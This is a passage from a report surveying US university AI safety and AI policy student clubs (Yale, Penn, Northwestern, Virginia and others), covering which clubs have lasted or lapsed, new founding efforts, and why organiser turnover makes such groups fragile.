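That April the group organised its first Pittsburgh AI Policy Hackathon, which involved no programming. Students from any college in the area could enter alone or in pairs, and had from 6 to 15 April to write a policy brief of under 1,500 words. The organisers planned to set each problem in a fictional near future, for example through an invented newspaper article or a memo to Congress. The best teams would present to judges on 19 April for a share of at least $4,000. According to the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *Pittsburgh AI Policy Hackathon, hosted by CASI*, 56 people had signed up, but it is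 unclear how many submitted a brief.

The planned topics were consumer fraud with AI, the concentration of corporate power in the AI industry, and privacy and copyright in training data. None of these is about losing control of AI. The last resembles the complaint about artists' unpaid work that critics raised against the movement in 2023. The organisers may have chosen familiar problems because they were recruiting law, economics and philosophy students with no background in AI. If so, the competition could attract people a reading group on scalable oversight would never reach, but the group would still have to interest them in its main subject.

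### Yale

Columbia and Carnegie Mellon each have one club that teaches both alignment and policy, while Yale students divided the subject between two clubs. The *Yale Daily News* article "AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms" described both Yale clubs in autumn 2025, along with a third, the Yale Artificial Intelligence Association, which runs technical projects and had recently rebuilt after nearly collapsing.

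Yale Artificial Intelligence Alignment (YAIA) is Yale's AI safety group in the strict sense. Yejun Yun, an undergraduate in the class of 2028, co-founded it in 2024; the other founders are unknown. The group focuses on AI's long-term risks, including catastrophic ones. Yun wanted members to learn "in some technical depth" how AI works, how it might develop and how people might control it. YAIA runs an eight-week fellowship on the main literature, reads papers and holds dinners where members discuss what it would mean for AI to surpass human intelligence within decades. It admitted 25 fellows in autumn 2024 and turned away many more applicants.

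The Yale Artificial Intelligence Policy Initiative (YAIPI) was founded in 2023, but its founders are not on record. It covers AI ethics, regulation and the effects of AI on society, especially for students without a technical background. Sydney Simpson, of the class of 2026, was its president in autumn 2025. Its main programme, the Turing Fellowship, is a six-week introduction to AI policy that enrolled more than 40 students that semester. The group had over 200 mailing list subscribers and held a brunch every two weeks to discuss subjects such as federal regulation and new AI models. It was also trying out policy research groups and discussing a joint project with the technical club.

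The two groups therefore differ more in where they start than in the subjects they cover. A YAIA member who asks how people might control advanced AI will soon have to consider regulation, and someone at a YAIPI brunch who asks what a new model can do needs some of the technical material. Simpson described the policy group's mission as raising "literacy around AI policy among the student body". That goal is broader and more modest than moving people into AI safety careers, so YAIPI's larger enrolment doesn't necessarily make it a bigger source of recruits.

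The balance is still the reverse of Georgia Tech's, where the technical course was much larger that semester. This may be partly because the policy club is a year older and because YAIA chose to keep its fellowship small despite having plenty of applicants. The students probably differ too, since an engineering school has more people who already know machine learning. A separate policy club can also attract students who would never sign up for anything with "alignment" in its name, but the two clubs must each find their own leaders, rooms and money.

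Autumn 2025 is the latest dated sign of activity for both groups.

### Washington

The University of Washington has a group called AI Alignment at the University of Washington. The university's *Student organizations* lists it among current AI-focused student groups, along with an Anti-AI AI Club. The alignment group's founders, founding date, leaders and activities are undocumented.

The group does not appear in the Allen School's *Student Organizations*, the computer science school's list of affiliated clubs for 2026–27. Affiliated clubs get $1,500, free classrooms up to five times a quarter and access to a weekly newsletter, which would help a group recruit programmers. But clubs must reapply every year, and the alignment group may never have applied. Neither its absence from the list nor its registration shows whether it still meets.

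## Which groups have lasted and which have lapsed

In the table below, a group counts as active if a dated page shows a programme, an event or officers in 2026. It counts as lapsed only if someone likely to know has reported that it is gone. Absence from a list of clubs isn't enough, and neither is a website that is no longer updated, since students can stop updating a site and keep meeting.

Chen's 2022 list is a good sample because he made it before anyone could know which groups would last. It includes eight US universities besides Harvard, MIT and Stanford.

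| University | AI safety activity in 2022 | Latest dated sign of life | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | AGI Safety Fundamentals | Kickoff, 3 September 2026 | Active |
| Berkeley | Reading group from the fall | Policy fellowship, fall 2025 | Unknown, probably active |
| Columbia | Reading group with its own syllabus | Social, 3 February 2026 | Active |
| NYU | EA club advertised a course | Press report, July 2023 | Probably lapsed |
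| Virginia | AGI Safety Fundamentals | Applications for two courses, late summer 2026 | Active, as a new group |
| Northwestern | AGI Safety Fundamentals | Governance course from 22 January 2026 | Active |
| Georgetown | EA club's AI reading group | Notice of a paused fellowship, fall 2025 | Unknown |
| UCLA | On Chen's list, no details | Workshop, about early 2025 | Unknown |

Four of the eight groups are active. Berkeley's very probably is too, because Chin and Rodskog ranked it among the field's strongest sources of talent in July 2026, though they mentioned no programme or event from that year.

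The test is lenient because a group can pass with one event in winter, and many leaders graduate a few months later. Northwestern's group passes because of a course that began in January, but it is unclear whether it was still running in the autumn.

### Old campuses, new clubs

All eight entries on Chen's list were EA clubs, while the four groups active in 2026 are separate organisations. This fits a wider pattern. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports about 70 AI safety groups, up from almost none a few years earlier, and many of them grew out of EA clubs and then became more independent. The table therefore shows whether students at a university were still working on AI safety, not whether a particular club survived.

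Virginia is the clearest example. Its EA club ran AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2022. Jason Chin first came across AI safety in the summer of 2025 and founded the Virginia AI Security Initiative in his last year at the university. He writes on his forum profile that he also played a small part in reviving the EA club. This suggests that the club had at least come close to lapsing, and for a year or more nobody at Virginia may have been organising anything on AI safety. Someone applying the same test in mid-2025 might well have concluded that organising there had ended. The new group was recruiting again in late summer 2026, which suggests that it has survived its first change of leaders.

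Northwestern's students also seem to have started over. In an undated profile, the Northwestern University AI Safety Club said it would begin with a weekly meeting to read and discuss one paper, then grow according to what members wanted. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* credits Matthew Khoriaty with founding the university's AI Safety and Governance Group. The two may be the same club under different names, and neither has a known founding date. By April 2025, students could apply for a six-week technical course with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion a week, according to *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship*. A governance course followed in January, with topics including AI in warfare, AI-assisted coups and copyright law.

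Georgetown is harder to judge. Effective Altruism Georgetown taught a five-week reading group on the fundamentals of AI, with a syllabus (*Georgetown EA Fall 2022 Intro to AI Reading Group*) meant to create a "talent pipeline" of policy and technical students. The Georgetown AI Association, which describes itself as a group of students and alumni, later offered an eight-week policy fellowship. It did not run the fellowship in fall 2025 and promised to resume in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. A Georgetown student was one of the two main organisers of a conference on AI policy careers in Washington in April 2026, so the campus had at least one capable organiser. But eight students from several universities planned the conference, so it can't count as the association's event.

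The latest known activity at UCLA is a 90-minute forecasting workshop held with a group called AI Safety at UCLA. The notice, *UCLA AI/AI Safety Forecasting Workshop + (tentative) DeepSeek r1 Q and A*, is undated, but DeepSeek released r1 in January 2025, so the workshop was probably planned around then.

### NYU and Penn

NYU's group is the one in the table most likely to have lapsed. The Washington Post named NYU among the universities with an AI safety group in July 2023, but three years later Chin and Rodskog listed it among those without one. There is no record of a closure notice, last event or student successor. Chin and Rodskog could have missed a small club, but they would probably have known about any group of a reasonable size because they work with Kairos, which funds most of the groups.

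NYU does have an Alignment Research Group, but professors lead it, so it offers no evidence about student clubs. NYU (2026) announced in July that Microsoft had picked the group for a new alliance of outside experts who test AI systems for weaknesses, and had given it $25,000 for language model research.

The University of Pennsylvania was not on Chen's list, but its group is much better documented. Safe AI @ Penn held weekly discussions of technical papers that anyone could attend, and the university's club directory lists it as having 20 to 50 members. The group kept a log on its website with ten entries from February 2023 to December 2024, seven of them about members' research. Members had papers accepted at several major conferences. One member helped develop control vectors, which steer a language model by adjusting its internal activity and were then added to a popular open-source program.

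The club's last recorded event was a talk on 22 November 2024 by a co-founder of Haize Labs, a start-up. According to the final entry, on 30 December, a second-year organiser had joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a member of technical staff, with no indication of whether the job involved safety. Another leader, Brandon Sayler, had graduated by the summer of 2025, when the ERA Fellowship listed him among its fellows. The club may have lost its leaders and stopped as a result, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

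Penn's directory entry still described the club as accepting members, but Hazem and galchen2 (2026) wrote in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!*, published on 5 August 2026, that the group had been active only until late 2024. Undated listings like this one can be out of date. The new group had two organisers, both about to start their second year, and two mentors. It was joining Pathfinder and trying to regain access to the old club's email, Slack workspace and directory page. Penn has an active group again by the test used here, though it had not yet held an event.

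### How many universities have a group

Penn's revival came about partly through the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Chin and Rodskog launched in July 2026. Rodskog had founded the group at UC Santa Barbara. The two compiled a dataset of US universities by hand and found groups at 37 of the top 100. They estimated that about 200,000 students attend top-30 universities without a group. They don't say in their post which ranking they used or how active a group had to be to count.

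They also published a list of 36 priority schools without a group, including Duke, Johns Hopkins and small colleges such as Bowdoin and Grinnell. If 37 of the top 100 have a group, 63 do not, so the list is incomplete. UCLA and Georgetown aren't on it, but that is only slight evidence that their groups survive.

The count still suggests substantial growth. It is more than three times the 11 US entries on Chen's 2022 list, even though Chin and Rodskog looked only at the top 100.

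Chin and Rodskog think so many universities lack a group because founding one takes an unusual student. The student must have heard of AI safety without a local group to explain it, know that programmes like Pathfinder exist, and be willing to accept the drawbacks. Founding a group can be frightening, because the founder has to speak in public and become known on campus as "the AI safety person", usually without a colleague. It also takes a lot of time, and the best candidates tend to be busy already.

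They plan to find these people by searching LinkedIn, Reddit, Discord servers and other online communities, and by asking for referrals. They hold a 20-minute call with each promising student to check how much the student knows, cares and can take on, then help the student look for co-founders, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. For the most promising groups, they are prepared to do some of the organising themselves through the autumn or send volunteers from other clubs. This help addresses the shortage of time, but the group still has to find its own organisers when the helpers leave.

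The project depends on there being capable founders at these universities who only need to be asked. Penn is encouraging, since Hazem and galchen2 credit the initiative with pushing them to begin. But Penn already had an active EA club, a university research centre for safe AI and the remains of an earlier group. In a reply under the same post, Hazem reported trying and failing to find people to start EA groups at four other Philadelphia-area colleges. This suggests that some campuses will be much harder than Penn, though it isn't a fair trial of the initiative, because those were EA groups and Hazem was one student with no staff.

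### New groups since 2025

Students were founding groups before the initiative existed. The Tufts AI Safety Student Association started in spring 2025. It ran its first technical fellowship for 12 people that fall and decided to expand it because demand was high. Pathfinder supports one of the group's leaders.

UC San Diego (2025) gives 10 September 2025 as the creation date of AI Alignment at UC San Diego, although students may have met before registering the club. One of its two stated purposes is to bring in people from fields outside computing, such as the social sciences. It has advertised an introductory fellowship and research projects. Two copies of its 2025–26 register entry list different officers, with only Edmund Bu on both. Three names are hidden on one copy, so the turnover may be smaller than it looks.

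Purdue's group has clearly lasted. It has no stated founding date, but it is at least several months older than its latest recruiting drive. Purdue University's *AI Safety Purdue Hosting 8-week course, "Intro to AI Safety Seminar* (2026) announced a course that "senior club members" would lead from February to April. By September, the group was holding a social every Tuesday and taking applications for general, policy and technical programmes, according to Purdue University's *AI Safety Purdue Club* (2026).

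The University of Arizona's club, SAFEAI (Safety, Alignment, Future, and Ethics of AI), has barely begun. Its page lists two officers, five members and no events, and still has placeholder text where the membership benefits should be. Another copy of the page marks the club as not yet registered. Neither copy is dated, so the club's status is unknown.

### Why groups lapse

*Reflections on building an AI policy student group* (2026) gives the fullest account of how fragile a new group can be. It describes the AI Policy Accelerator at George Washington University, which a student in the last semester of a degree founded in January 2026. The club focuses on policy and welcomes people who doubt that AI is dangerous, so it is not strictly an AI safety group, but it has the same kind of funding and the same problems. The founder estimates spending about 15 hours a week on it, and more than 25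 in the busiest weeks, which was more than any single class took. About five other organisers spent around five hours each, for a total of some 40 hours a week to run a club with about a dozen regular members.

Much of that work produced less than the founder had hoped. Recruiting took a month of a semester that lasted just over three months. Twelve people joined a writing fellowship, the most time-consuming part of the programme, and five finished it. Then three of the main organisers left the university. The founder had chosen a successor and planned to spend the summer preparing her, but regretted not starting the club as a first- or second-year student.

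The founder also thought the club would probably not have been worth the time if it closed soon after. This seems too harsh. Members who learned something or found a job would still have benefited, and the papers by Penn's students outlasted their club. But a founder spends most of the first semester on set-up work, which is wasted if nobody takes over.

Successors usually have to come from the few people who stay after an introductory course. A commenter from Georgia Tech's EA club told the Georgetown organisers that relatively few people who completed its introductory programme joined a later one. *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*, from Northwestern's AI Safety & Governance student group, calls experienced facilitators "a real bottleneck" that keeps the group from accepting more people. A shortage of facilitators therefore also reduces the number of people who could facilitate the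 next course.

Money seems to matter less. The George Washington club spent a low four-figure sum in its first semester, and Kairos paid most of it. Penn's club went quiet while Open Philanthropy was still funding student organisers, although it is unclear whether the club had any funding.

Money did play a part in the decline of Yale's general AI club, the Yale Artificial Intelligence Association. It is not an AI safety group, but any student club could have the same troubles. Its co-president Ananya Krishna told the Yale Daily News that the leadership had been less effective than it needed to be and that "communication and funding fell through". By the end of the academic year about five members remained. Over the summer of 2025, under new leaders, they brought in new people and reorganised the club so thoroughly that Krishna called it "functionally new". It now concentrates on hackathons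 and student-run projects.

Having professors who work on AI safety is not enough to keep a student group going. NYU has an alignment research group, but its student group seems to have disappeared, and Penn's lapsed even though the university has a centre for safe AI. George Washington University had a technical AI safety lab for graduate students and popular courses on AI policy, but no student group on AI until 2026. Because professors stay after students graduate, a committed one should help a group last, but only by doing something for the club itself, as Stuart Russell did at Berkeley when he let SPAR's students earn academic credit.

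An older student club can provide some of the same continuity. The George Washington founder set up the accelerator inside the campus chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a national organisation for students who want foreign policy careers. The chapter already had official status, a mailing list and some money, which saved the new club a lot of paperwork. If the accelerator loses its organisers, the chapter will probably still exist, and the next student who wants to run an AI policy group won't have to spend weeks regaining access to accounts.
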